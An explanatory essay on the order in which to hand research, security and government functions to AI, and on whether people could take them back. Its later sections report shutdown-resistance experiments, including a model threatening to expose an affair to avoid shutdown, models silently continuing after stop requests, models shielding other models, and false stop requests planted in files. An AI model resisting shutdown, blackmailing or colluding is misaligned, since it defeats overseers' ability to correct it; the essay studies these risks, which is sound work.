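# Which functions to hand to AI first: research, security or government

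## What does it mean to hand functions to AI in stages?

In a staged handoff, people pass functions to AI systems one after another. For example, an AI company's systems might begin by writing most of its code, while engineers read as much of it as they can. A year later, the systems also choose which experiments to run, because they follow the results more closely than the staff do. The company then sets them to guard its data centres, since attackers now use AI too and no human team reacts fast enough. Finally, the government, which has no comparable expertise of its own, asks the same systems what to do about foreign rivals and the next model. None of these steps looks like giving up control, but after the fourth, one family of systems builds its own successors, guards the buildings it runs in, and supplies the advice officials would need to change any of this.

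The company could have taken the steps in another order, or stopped after two. A government could reverse the order and let AI systems run its tax offices long before letting them work in a laboratory. The order matters because people may discover halfway through that they have trusted the wrong system, and their options then depend on which functions they have already handed over.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. A scheming system hides its misaligned aims to gain or keep influence, so good conduct in small jobs is only weak evidence of good conduct in large ones. A corrigible system accepts correction, replacement and shutdown by the people in charge. Recall means taking a delegated function back from an AI system, even if the system resists, and the point of no return is the moment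 after which a recall cannot succeed without the AI systems' consent. People accept these dangers mostly because of outside risk, which is danger from sources other than the systems they are trusting, such as a rival AI project, a war or an engineered disease.

Handing functions to AI in stages means moving from full suspicion of AI systems towards full deference to them, one function at a time. *Handoff* (2026), a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong that Cleo Nardo last edited in August, takes the AI company as its standard case. The AI systems there might choose between research agendas, decide how to develop and release their successors, and manage relations with governments, clients and competitors. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, describes a spectrum from suspicion to deference. At one end, developers treat every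 system as a worst-case schemer, and at the other they have no working control and trust the AI with everything. In between, people can defer to AI systems in some areas where the work is hard to check and keep doing the work themselves in others.

The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft notes on how a responsible AI company should proceed, advises against a gradual shift of responsibilities, which would probably be riskier than a crisp, intentional and well-planned handoff. The notes also include a guess that companies will never decide on a handoff, and will find one day that their people are too slow to follow events. Making a deliberate decision at every stage avoids some of this drift, but not all of it, because a board can approve four steps on their individual merits without considering their combined effect.

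### Trust and decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Daniel Kokotajlo, March 2026), a draft posted for comment, distinguishes two kinds of handoff. A trust handoff has happened once AI systems could seize control if they chose to, so people depend on them not to. A decision handoff has happened once AI systems make the important decisions in practice, even if people formally approve them.

People can hand over both trust and decision-making in small amounts. A programmer who lets an AI system write most of a codebase, knowing that it could slip in security holes unnoticed, has handed over a little trust. If the programmer then stops thinking about the design and accepts every suggestion that isn't obviously absurd, they have handed over a little decision-making too. Kokotajlo uses the terms without qualification only for very large cases, in which people entrust AI with the ability to take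 over the world or with steering society as a whole.

He pictures a decision handoff as a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, and nobody would overrule him if he objected. But an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and can mostly ignore the king's.

The story doesn't say whether the vizier could depose the king, and the two handoffs differ on this point. If the palace guard obeys only the king, the vizier makes every decision but cannot seize power. Now suppose the guard obeys the vizier, but the king has grown up and insists on settling taxes and wars himself. The vizier then decides very little, yet the king keeps his throne only because the vizier lets him.

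With AI systems, a trust handoff without a decision handoff is easier to imagine than the reverse. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, human leaders keep arguing and giving orders for months after the AI systems become able to take over. In the reverse case, AI systems would settle all the important questions but be monitored so well that they could not seize power even if they tried. Kokotajlo thinks this is possible but finds it hard to picture on a large scale, so he expects a decision handoff to come somewhat after a trust handoff. On a small scale, handing over decisions without trust is common. For example, a city could let an AI system draw up all its bus timetables and cancel the arrangement the same day.

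The two handoffs also call for different evidence. Kokotajlo compares the people in charge to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board, push out its members and become impossible to dismiss. Another would never do such things and would obey every order, but might still be the wrong choice because her values or appetite for risk would take the charity in a direction the board doesn't want. Evidence of honesty and obedience reduces the first worry but does little to reduce the second. A commenter from the Redwood side added competence as a third worry, because full decision handoff needs systems that are wise even on questions whose answers nobody can easily check, such as what a company's safety strategy should be.

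Kokotajlo's rough rule is that people should hand over trust only if the AI systems are trustworthy, though he grants that the alternatives might be worse, for instance in an arms race on the edge of war. The same commenter put more weight on this exception and thought it quite plausible that people should give up control while there is still a serious chance that the systems are scheming. They disagree about how large outside risks are compared with the risk from the AI systems themselves, and the same question arises for every function that anyone proposes to hand over. Kokotajlo expects the people who run AI programmes to hand over trust too early and decisions too late.

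It is hard to tell where decision handoff begins when an AI gives advice. One reader of the post asked about a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on briefings written by an AI system, and suggested calling this "epistemic handoff". The same thing happens in the fourth stage of the company's story, where the AI already influences decisions as an adviser although nobody has delegated any to it.

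### Is there a line to cross?

A commenter called Onni objected under the post that both concepts are slippery, and that it doesn't help to reduce a spectrum to a yes-or-no question and then to an event with a date. The post offers some support for this objection. Kokotajlo mentions AI systems that watch one another as a way humanity might never hand over trust, but later describes much the same arrangement as one extreme of a trust handoff, because people would still lose control if all the systems colluded.

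Onni drew a comparison with human society. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and workers as a class could expropriate shareholders if they all acted together. Hardly anyone would describe this as shareholders "handing off trust" to the working class, because incentives and the difficulty of coordination make the danger remote. A loose definition also allows a bad argument, in which someone defends the modest claim that AI systems in an automated economy could take over if they all joined in, then argues as if they had shown that a very risky handoff is inevitable. Onni also doubted that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like handing off trust. Onni thought it more natural to ask how much oversight there is, how well people have designed the checks and balances, and whether power sits with one AI system or with many competing ones.

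Kokotajlo liked the comparison with the working class, said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms, and asked for better ones. He did not accept that the concepts are unfalsifiable, though he agreed that they would be more useful if they were easier to measure. He had already written in the post that both handoffs are matters of degree and that he treats them as binary only for ease of communication. He also gave a practical reason for keeping two terms. When he objects that a plan hands over to AI as soon as possible, his objection is about trust, but he expects the reply that the systems will stay in the data centre and humans will make all the important decisions.

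Onni's criticism is a strong objection to putting a date on the trust handoff. It matters less for choosing the order in which to hand over functions, because we can compare functions without knowing exactly where the handoff begins. For example, we can usefully judge whether control of a data centre's locks would add more to what AI systems could seize than control of its experiment schedule would. But the criticism does rule out any plan that relies on people recognising the handoff when it arrives.

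### The functions

The functions that a company or a state might hand to AI fall into three groups: research, security, and administration and government. Two of these groups need further division because each combines tasks that confer very different amounts of power.

| Function | Examples | What the AI systems then hold |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Designing experiments, writing training code, alignment research, building successor models | Access to code and computing power, and influence over the next generation of AI |
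| Defensive security | Repairing software, spotting intruders, detecting pathogens | Detailed knowledge of weak points, and often deep access to the systems they protect |
| Enforcement | Seizing equipment, disabling a rival's computers, arrest, military force | The means to compel people and other AI systems |
| Routine administration | Processing tax returns, benefit claims and permits | Records, and the daily running of offices |
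| Rule-making | Drafting laws, setting budgets, negotiating treaties | The terms on which everyone else acts |

Defensive security makes systems and people harder to attack. Enforcement is the power to stop, seize, disable, arrest or use force. A rough test is whether the act overrides somebody's will. Fixing a flaw in a hospital's software needs only the hospital's permission, but shutting down the attacker's server in another country is done without the attacker's consent. Likewise, detecting a dangerous virus in waste water is defence, while confining a town's residents to their homes is enforcement. The company's third stage could involve either. A system that "guards the data centre" may only report intruders, or it may also lock doors and cancel passwords, which would allow it to shut out staff as well as intruders.

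The line between routine administration, which applies rules that people have made, and rule-making, which sets them, also blurs. A benefits office has to interpret phrases such as "reasonable effort to find work", and an AI system that does this in a million cases has in effect written the rule. A country could reach a decision handoff this way without any minister having proposed one.

Sorting AI's uses by function is not new. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did it in 2022 for an imagined company, "Magma", that is close to building AI powerful enough to transform the world and has a lead of between six months and two years. Once Magma has systems that are both that powerful and reliably aligned, he gave them six kinds of work:

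- alignment research on still stronger systems;
- finding and patching security holes;
- defence, deterrence and "hardening", which included filling the economy with safe systems so that dangerous ones would find it harder to make money;
- detecting dangerous AI systems and obstructing them;
- monitoring and enforcing agreements on AI development;
- advice on the overall situation.

Karnofsky's list closely matches the table in research and defensive security. Two of his six entries involve enforcement, as does a separate heading of drastic measures, where governments suppress dangerous AI projects by cyberattack or the threat of military force. Ordinary administration has no entry, partly because he meant to leave the world's governments much as they were. He did not arrange the six in a sequence. They all belong to a period that starts after somebody has good reason to believe that the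 systems are aligned. Before that, he had Magma concentrate on alignment and on its own security, with growing help from AI on security. A staged handoff raises the harder case, in which people hand over the early functions while they are still unsure whether the systems are aligned, partly in the hope that the work will make them surer.

### What decides an order

Where a function belongs in the sequence depends partly on how much it helps with the next stage. Jozdien (2026), in *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, ranks research directions partly by how quickly they lead to the alignment of superintelligent systems. Trying to cure scheming by making models robust against every kind of hostile input might get there, but Jozdien would expect faster progress from tools that find a model's objectives inside it and target those. A similar test works across functions. AI systems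 that process permits may save a state a great deal of money without helping anyone learn whether the next system deserves trust, while alignment research might help with that. Security and enforcement help by providing more time, since security can keep thieves from stealing a model and enforcement can stop a reckless rival.

The other question is how hard the function is to take back. The *Handoff* entry lists reversibility as a dimension separate from trust and decision-making. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, suggests that AI systems might voluntarily hand decisions back to people, and thinks this likely enough that nobody should dismantle human decision-making institutions in the meantime. This differs from a recall, in which people take the function back themselves. A voluntary handback depends on the AI systems' goodwill, and people need a recall most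 when that goodwill is missing. A recall therefore has to work even if the AI systems resist, which requires, among other things, people who can still do the job.

The most useful functions to hand over can also be the hardest to take back. Stopping a rival project by force might gain more time than anything else on the list, but the systems that could do it are the ones people would least like to have to dismiss. The difficulty of taking back a function also depends on which others have been handed over. While human guards control access to the data centre, a company that distrusts its research system can cut the power. Once it has handed security to the same system, or to a close copy, it has to regain control of the building before it can take back the research.

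## What does it take to take a function back?

If the AI company in the earlier example came to distrust the systems running its research, an engineer could in principle switch them off in seconds. To take the function back, though, someone would also have to notice the problem and persuade colleagues that it is real. Others would have to keep the research going or accept that it stops, and the systems would have to stay off.

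### Four conditions

People can take a function back from AI only if they notice that something is wrong, can agree to act, still have the skill and staff to do the work, and can enforce the decision.

People notice faults much more easily in some functions than in others. Passengers will report a badly planned bus route on the first morning. If a research system steers experiments away from a dangerous property of the next model, a year may pass before anyone understands any trace it leaves, and a scheming system would try to prevent them from ever understanding it. People also have to notice the fault while they can still take the function back, which is harder when the reports they rely on come from the system they ought to suspect.

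Taking a function back also requires agreement, because the person who notices a problem can rarely act alone. An engineer might find strange entries in the company's logs, and the AI systems might offer an innocent explanation that would take weeks to check. Meanwhile, a rival is three months behind, and every day of stoppage costs money. Evidence of hidden aims will probably be ambiguous in this way, and the managers who have gained most from the systems have the most reason to accept the innocent explanation. In a government, the decision may also need the consent of several ministries, a court or an ally.

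Once an AI system stops performing a function, somebody else has to do the work. A laboratory can pause its experiments for a month, but a state can't stop paying pensions for that long, and a country under attack can't leave its air defences unattended for even an hour. The shorter the interruption a function can tolerate, the more important it is to have trained people already in place. Another AI system could take over, but a close copy of the system people no longer trust probably has the same faults.

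To take a function back from an AI system, people must be able to stop the system and prevent it from resuming the work through copies of itself, accounts it still holds, or other AI systems that act for it. This requires them to control something the system doesn't, which they may no longer do if they have also handed over security.

A well-behaved AI system would solve only part of this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) starts from a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, which says that a corrigible system should accept correction and shutdown, refrain from manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. Such a system would not hide its faults or fight a recall, but it couldn't make a divided board agree or bring back the staff whom the company dismissed two years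 earlier.

### Recovering authority and undoing damage

Taking back authority over a function does not undo what the AI system has already done with it. A company can take back the power to release models, but it can't retrieve a model that thousands of people have already copied. A ministry can return benefit decisions to human officials in a day, but by then the people the AI system wrongly refused have missed their rent. In research, the damage can keep growing after the recall. If a distrusted system wrote the training code for its successor, the successor may inherit its faults, and people have to find and retrain it too.

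*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, draws a similar distinction. It rates twelve scenarios for the loss of control over AI by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It then derives three degrees from these ratings. People can contain a "deviation" fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is possible but difficult and may require great sacrifices. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

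Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether people can recover it. The code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, both written by large groups of experts, describe it as a situation with no clear path to regaining control.

A successful recall limits how long harm continues, but it cannot reduce the severity of harm already done. A mistaken military strike may kill hundreds of people even if a general can revoke the authority behind it in a minute. A slightly unfair benefits system does little harm on any one day but may last for years because nobody notices. People deciding which functions to hand over first therefore need to ask how much harm a system could do before the recall, as well as whether the recall would succeed.

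### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation helps to show how much depends on the chance that a recall works. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that delegating a function to an AI system yields a benefit *b* per period if the system is trustworthy, which has probability *p*, and causes a loss *L* per period if it is not. There are *N* periods. After the first, people learn whether the system is trustworthy, even if they have not yet delegated the function. If they have delegated it to an untrustworthy system, they can take it back with probability *r*.

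If people wait one period, they gain and lose nothing during it. They then delegate only if the system has turned out trustworthy, so they expect *pb*(*N* − 1). If they delegate at once, they expect *pbN* from the good case. In the bad case they lose *L* in the first period, and with probability 1 − *r* the recall fails and they lose *L* in each of the remaining *N* − 1 periods too.

A trustworthy system gets the job from the second period onwards under either plan, so those benefits cancel out. Delegating now therefore beats waiting only if

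*pb* > (1 − *p*)*L*[1 + (1 − *r*)(*N* − 1)].

The left side is the expected benefit from a single period. The right side is the total expected loss, including losses in later periods when people cannot get the function back. With *p* = 0.9, *b* = 1 and *N* = 50, the largest loss per period that people should accept is as follows.

| Chance that a recall succeeds (*r*) | Largest tolerable loss per period (*L*) |
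|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 0.66 | about 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.18 |

If a recall is certain to work, people can risk using a system that might do nine times as much harm per period as a good system would do good. A one-in-ten chance that the recall fails cuts the harm they can risk by about five-sixths. If no recall is possible, a system that is 90% likely to be trustworthy is still a bad bet, even if its worst conduct would be fairly mild.

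The row for 0.66 comes from the four conditions. If each holds with probability 0.9 and they are independent, all four hold with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. People who feel fairly confident about each condition should therefore be much less confident about the recall. Independence is a convenient assumption but probably false, because an organisation that is careless about one thing tends to be careless about others. If the failures coincide, *r* could be as high as 0.9, and if they never do, it would be 0.6. The tolerable loss therefore lies between about 0.4 and 1.5.

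The tolerable loss also depends on how long a failed recall would last. With *r* at 0.9, it is about 4.7 over ten periods but only about 0.18 over 500, the same as when recall is impossible over 50 periods. A function that people will eventually recover, perhaps because a contract expires or a machine wears out, is much safer to experiment with than one they might lose for good.

The reasoning comes from the economics of option value, the value of keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could afterwards restore. They showed that if people expect to learn more later, they should count the loss of the option as an extra cost of acting now, even if they are not averse to risk.

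The model leaves out two things that matter a great deal for AI, and they pull in different directions.

The case for a delay assumes that time will reveal whether an AI system can be trusted, and a scheming system would try to prevent this by doing good work for as long as it needed to. It would do harm later, probably all at once, when it had more power. People would then learn little from a delay unless they used it to run tests that the system couldn't recognize as tests.

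On the other hand, delegation itself may teach people things that waiting cannot. People can't learn how an AI system handles a million tax returns without letting it handle them. If people can learn the truth only by delegating, the alternative to delegating now is never delegating, and all 50 periods of benefit are at stake. The tolerable loss is then 50 times as large at every value of *r*. With *r* at 0.9, it rises from about 1.5 to about 76. This is a good reason to start early with functions where faults show up quickly and do limited harm. The reason is much weaker where faults stay hidden, because people would bear the harm without learning from it.

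Outside risk is easier to fit into the model. If a dangerous rival is close behind, the benefit of having the function in the first period may be far larger than usual, and the tolerable loss rises in proportion.

### Alignment, accuracy and reach

The illustration takes the size of the possible loss as given. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing what determines it in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, published in the proceedings of the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They ask when a person should let an AI system decide on her behalf while she is unsure of both its goals and the extent of its knowledge.

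Their answer depends on trade-offs among three properties of the system. Alignment is how closely the system's objectives match the person's. Accuracy is how good its beliefs are. Reach is the set of actions it can take, which also affects the decisions it will face. People already accept some misalignment in return for competence when they trust investment advisers whose fees they would rather not pay and doctors who spend less time on them than they would like.

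Herrmann and colleagues prove that handing over every possible decision requires near perfection. If the person and the system share values, she must trust its beliefs completely, meaning that whenever she learns it expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she must come to expect the same. If their values may differ, she must come to agree with its ranking of every pair of options once she learns what it believes and wants. Hardly any human or artificial adviser meets this standard.

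Handing over a particular kind of decision is much easier to justify. The person compares how well she would do, on average, on the decisions she expects to face with how well the system would do, by her standards, on the decisions it would face. Competence can make up for misalignment, but it doesn't always. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains a loss of 5, a gain of 3 or a gain of 8, all equally likely. Bob, who could decide for her, learns one amount that is not in the box. But his own payoff is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, and she doesn't know which. Alice does better to open the box herself without the clue.

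In another example, Alice and Bob differ only in reach. Alice can choose among three gambles. Bob has the same beliefs and values and follows the same rule, but he also has access to two boxes that contain only prizes. That alone makes delegating to him worthwhile, and Alice could pay him a modest fee and still be better off. The paper also notes that greater reach can make things much worse if the additional options are bad.

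The functions differ most in reach, meaning what the AI is able to do in the job. If a company gave the same model a job in research, security or a permit office, its aims would be the same in all three, and its accuracy would vary with its knowledge of the field. Its reach would come almost entirely from the job. In the permit office, it could approve or refuse applications. In research, it could write code that runs on the company's computers. In security, it could cancel the passwords of the people who might want to remove it.

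The last example also shows how reach affects the chance of a recall. Some jobs include actions that would prevent a recall, such as deleting the logs that would reveal a fault. In the illustration, such a job both increases *L* and reduces *r*. The paper doesn't deal with this, because it covers a single decision to delegate and leaves sequences of decisions to future work. It also treats both parties as ideal reasoners who always maximise expected value. The paper defends this as a benchmark but grants that real AI systems don't behave this way.

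People can change a system's reach much more easily than its aims. Stix and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether a task needs each resource they give an AI system, to consider everything the system could do with that resource, and to grant only the permissions the task requires. They warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant more. A company that remains unsure about a model's aims can still narrow the model's job, though some jobs, most obviously enforcement, depend on the system's reach.

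### Do people keep the skill?

The most direct evidence on whether people lose a skill they share with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced such a tool in a trial where it was on for some days and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the days when it was off to see how the doctors performed without it.

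Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before an AI tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards, when working without it. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

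This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have found less because they were busier. The centres with the highest initial detection rates saw the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling in its literature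 search.

A later trial in Norway suggests the opposite. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, who each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The rates for the six experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% in the three periods. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning.

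The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be a temporary effect that fades once the tool is gone. That would be good news for recalls, which resemble the Norwegian arrangement more closely. But the trial had weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all of them were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

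Even the more pessimistic result would not prevent a recall, because people who take a function back need only be good enough to keep it going. Doctors who find adenomas in 22% of patients instead of 28% are doing the job worse, but they can still do it. A bigger problem is that both studies looked at AI that assisted doctors rather than replaced them. The tool pointed out possible growths, while the doctor still steered the camera, judged what it showed and removed the growths. After a full handoff, the staff would do none of this. They might spend years on other work, or leave, and new people would never learn. Neither study measured how fast skill disappears under those conditions, but it seems likely to disappear faster than it does with assistance.

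### Do AI systems stop when people tell them to?

A recall is far easier to enforce if the AI system complies, but there is a theoretical reason to worry that it won't. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. Most goals are easier for an agent to pursue while it is running, so many agents would seem to have this preference.

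One assumption is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad points out that some natural replies involve rejecting this. He also gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. An agent's preferences can depend on what someone has asked of it. We would need experiments to find out whether training gives AI systems preferences of this kind.

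Early tests of whether AI models would accept being shut down had alarming results. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose results Thorstad reports, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would lead to their shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and continued to later problems 88% to 95% of the time.

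These rates depended heavily on the models' instructions. When the models were instructed to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was explicitly told that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, examined the same kind of test. From Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, the team concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished once the instructions made clear that shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, it also vanished when the team told the models why they had to stop, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

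Readers of the DeepMind investigation disagreed about how much it settles. Some thought the models showed no general wish to survive, because shutdown happened to block a task and the models had not understood which instruction took priority. Others thought a model might well see that staying on serves many goals but give this less weight than a clear order. On that view, longer training on extended tasks could change that weighting. The results of Anthropic's blackmail test are also hard to explain by ambiguity alone, because direct instructions not to blackmail reduced the behavior without ending it.

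Thorstad thinks the evidence falls well short of supporting fears of catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues tested one kind of task, in which resistance would have done no terrible harm. Most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions reduced it. These are fair points against a prediction of human extinction, but they count for less when the question is whether a company can remove an AI system from a job. A company could fail to do that without any catastrophe, and instructions in real workplaces are often unclear. Resistance from a single model is also a serious problem for anyone who has handed that model a function.

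There is now less reason to worry about relying on a single task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop at different points in 150 existing records of AI systems at work, mostly on programming tasks. It tested seven recent models with six kinds of request, for a total of 63,000 tests. Each model could check whether the request really came from its operator. Under these conditions, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The failure rates of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were at or below 0.3% on all three.

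The results changed when the models could not check where the request came from. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2. Its last column covers a further test, in which stopping was a mistake because the researchers had hidden false stop requests in files and data that the models read while working.

| Model | Failed to stop, request verifiable | Failed to stop, request not verifiable | False requests obeyed, out of 32 |
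|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 always stopped when it could verify the request, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not verify. It obeyed only one of the 32 false requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped no matter who asked. Both habits are risky in an AI system that guards something, because the first could lead it to ignore its owner in an emergency and the second could let an intruder shut it down. A company that wants to be able to recall a system therefore needs a reliable way to prove who is giving the order, and it has to set this up before it hands the function over.

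In the sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models often gave as their reason that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because it had completed a repair but not yet submitted it. This looks more like a misplaced effort to finish the task than an effort to survive, but either way the system keeps running when someone needs it to stop.

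On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most of the models that failed to stop kept issuing commands without announcing a refusal or a delay. Such silent non-compliance also makes a failing recall harder to notice, since an overseer who watched only for open refusals would have missed most of the cases.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their tests. The models were pursuing tasks that users had given them, and a model with misaligned aims of its own might resist more. The tests began when a request arrived, so a system that manipulated its operator into never making one would have scored perfectly. Each test ended with the model's answer, so nobody checked whether a model that agreed to stop would stay off. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Other AI systems, acting as judges, rated the benchmark conversations as almost certainly evaluations, but were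 less sure about the sessions with real developers.

Taking a function back may also depend on how AI systems treat one another, because people will probably use some of them to monitor and replace others. Fortune (2026) reported on research at the University of California in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. They did this more often when they knew the other models existed. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the way people protect one another, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. Either way, a company would be unwise to let one AI system remove another without human supervision.

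For most of today's tasks, an AI system's failure to stop is a nuisance, because the operator can end the program from outside. It becomes dangerous when the system's job gives it some way to prevent this. The best models' low rates of failing to stop are encouraging evidence about ordinary requests in programming work, but weak evidence about how a system would behave if it had misaligned aims, knew that people had turned against it, and controlled the building.

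### Could AI systems hand functions back unasked?

People may not always have to force AI systems to return decisions, and Cleo Nardo gives several reasons why the systems might do so voluntarily. They might conclude that the handoff was a mistake by people's own standards, because too few people had agreed to it or because the outside risks were smaller than everyone thought. They might complete the limited task they were put in charge of. Or they might find that going further would require greater capabilities or take them into unfamiliar conditions, and that they couldn't make themselves trustworthy there. Nardo also raises the odd possibility that a misaligned AI system might know it is misaligned and still be honest enough on this one point to step down. Nobody knows how likely such a system is, and the other reasons give people little assurance if the system they trusted is untrustworthy.

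Even a sincere offer to return a function may come too late. One reader replied to Nardo that keeping human institutions in place is probably not enough. A ministry can keep its staff and formal powers while losing the ability to govern. During a handoff, people would mainly answer the AI systems' questions and review their proposals. Judging someone else's plan is a different skill from making one under pressure and carrying it out, and people learn to judge well partly by doing the work themselves. AI systems would also tend to take over the most demanding decisions first, which are the ones that teach people the most.

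The reader added that this decline would be hard to see. Officials could write sensible comments on AI proposals for years after they had lost the ability to write comparable proposals themselves. If the systems performed well, no crisis would expose the loss, and paying people to practise would look like waste.

The colonoscopy studies don't test this, since the doctors in them never stopped doing the work. But the reader's argument is plausible, and it applies equally to a forced recall and a voluntary return. The reader left open how people could stay competent. One modest idea comes from the Polish centres, which switched the AI off on some days for a trial. Without those days, nobody could have measured how the doctors did on their own. A company or a ministry could likewise reserve a share of the real work for people throughout the handoff, including some of the hard cases. This would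 keep them in practice and reveal any decline. It would also mean accepting slower and possibly worse work the whole time, which would become harder to justify as the AI systems improved.

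## Should research be handed over first?

AI companies already intend to hand over some research early. Jozdien notes in *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* that the safety plans of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rely on automated alignment researchers as a first line of defence. Making very capable AI systems safe may take an enormous amount of work, and the few people who can do it work more slowly than machines. People can also examine research before anyone acts on it, whereas a military strike takes effect at once. If the research goes well, every function people hand over later will go to a better-aligned system.

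Suppose a company is three months ahead of a reckless rival, and the safety work it needs would take its staff 25 years. To finish before the rival catches up, it would have to work 100 times faster. It can't do that by hiring, because too few people have the training, so it must find more time or use AI.

### The alignment MVP

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, suggested aiming for a "minimum viable product" (MVP) for alignment. In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this to mean AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

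Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build an MVP and use it to do the rest faster. But they might be able to build the MVP and still be unable to build the superintelligence without its help. So he thinks it was a mistake to ask how hard alignment would be for humans working unaided. People generally don't expect humans to build superintelligence by hand either, since they assume that AI will gradually take over the work of making AI more capable.

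He accepts that the plan could fail. Some people dispute his view that an MVP would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. Even unlimited research at the level of top human experts might not be enough, in which case people would have to refrain from building superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers before building it. A company could also have a good MVP but give it too little time or computing power.

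An alignment MVP doesn't have to involve a full handoff. People could keep supervising the research even if the AI systems were better at it than they were. The value of this supervision depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Much alignment research seems to him like ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging, though it is harder to judge than a task with a numerical score. He is less confident about conceptual research, where the main way to check an argument is to think about it. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

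Checking also takes time. Suppose an AI system works *k* times as fast as a person, and someone must check each result before the next piece of work can start. If checking takes a fraction *c* of the time a person would have needed to do the work, research goes 1/(*c* + 1/*k*) times as fast as before.

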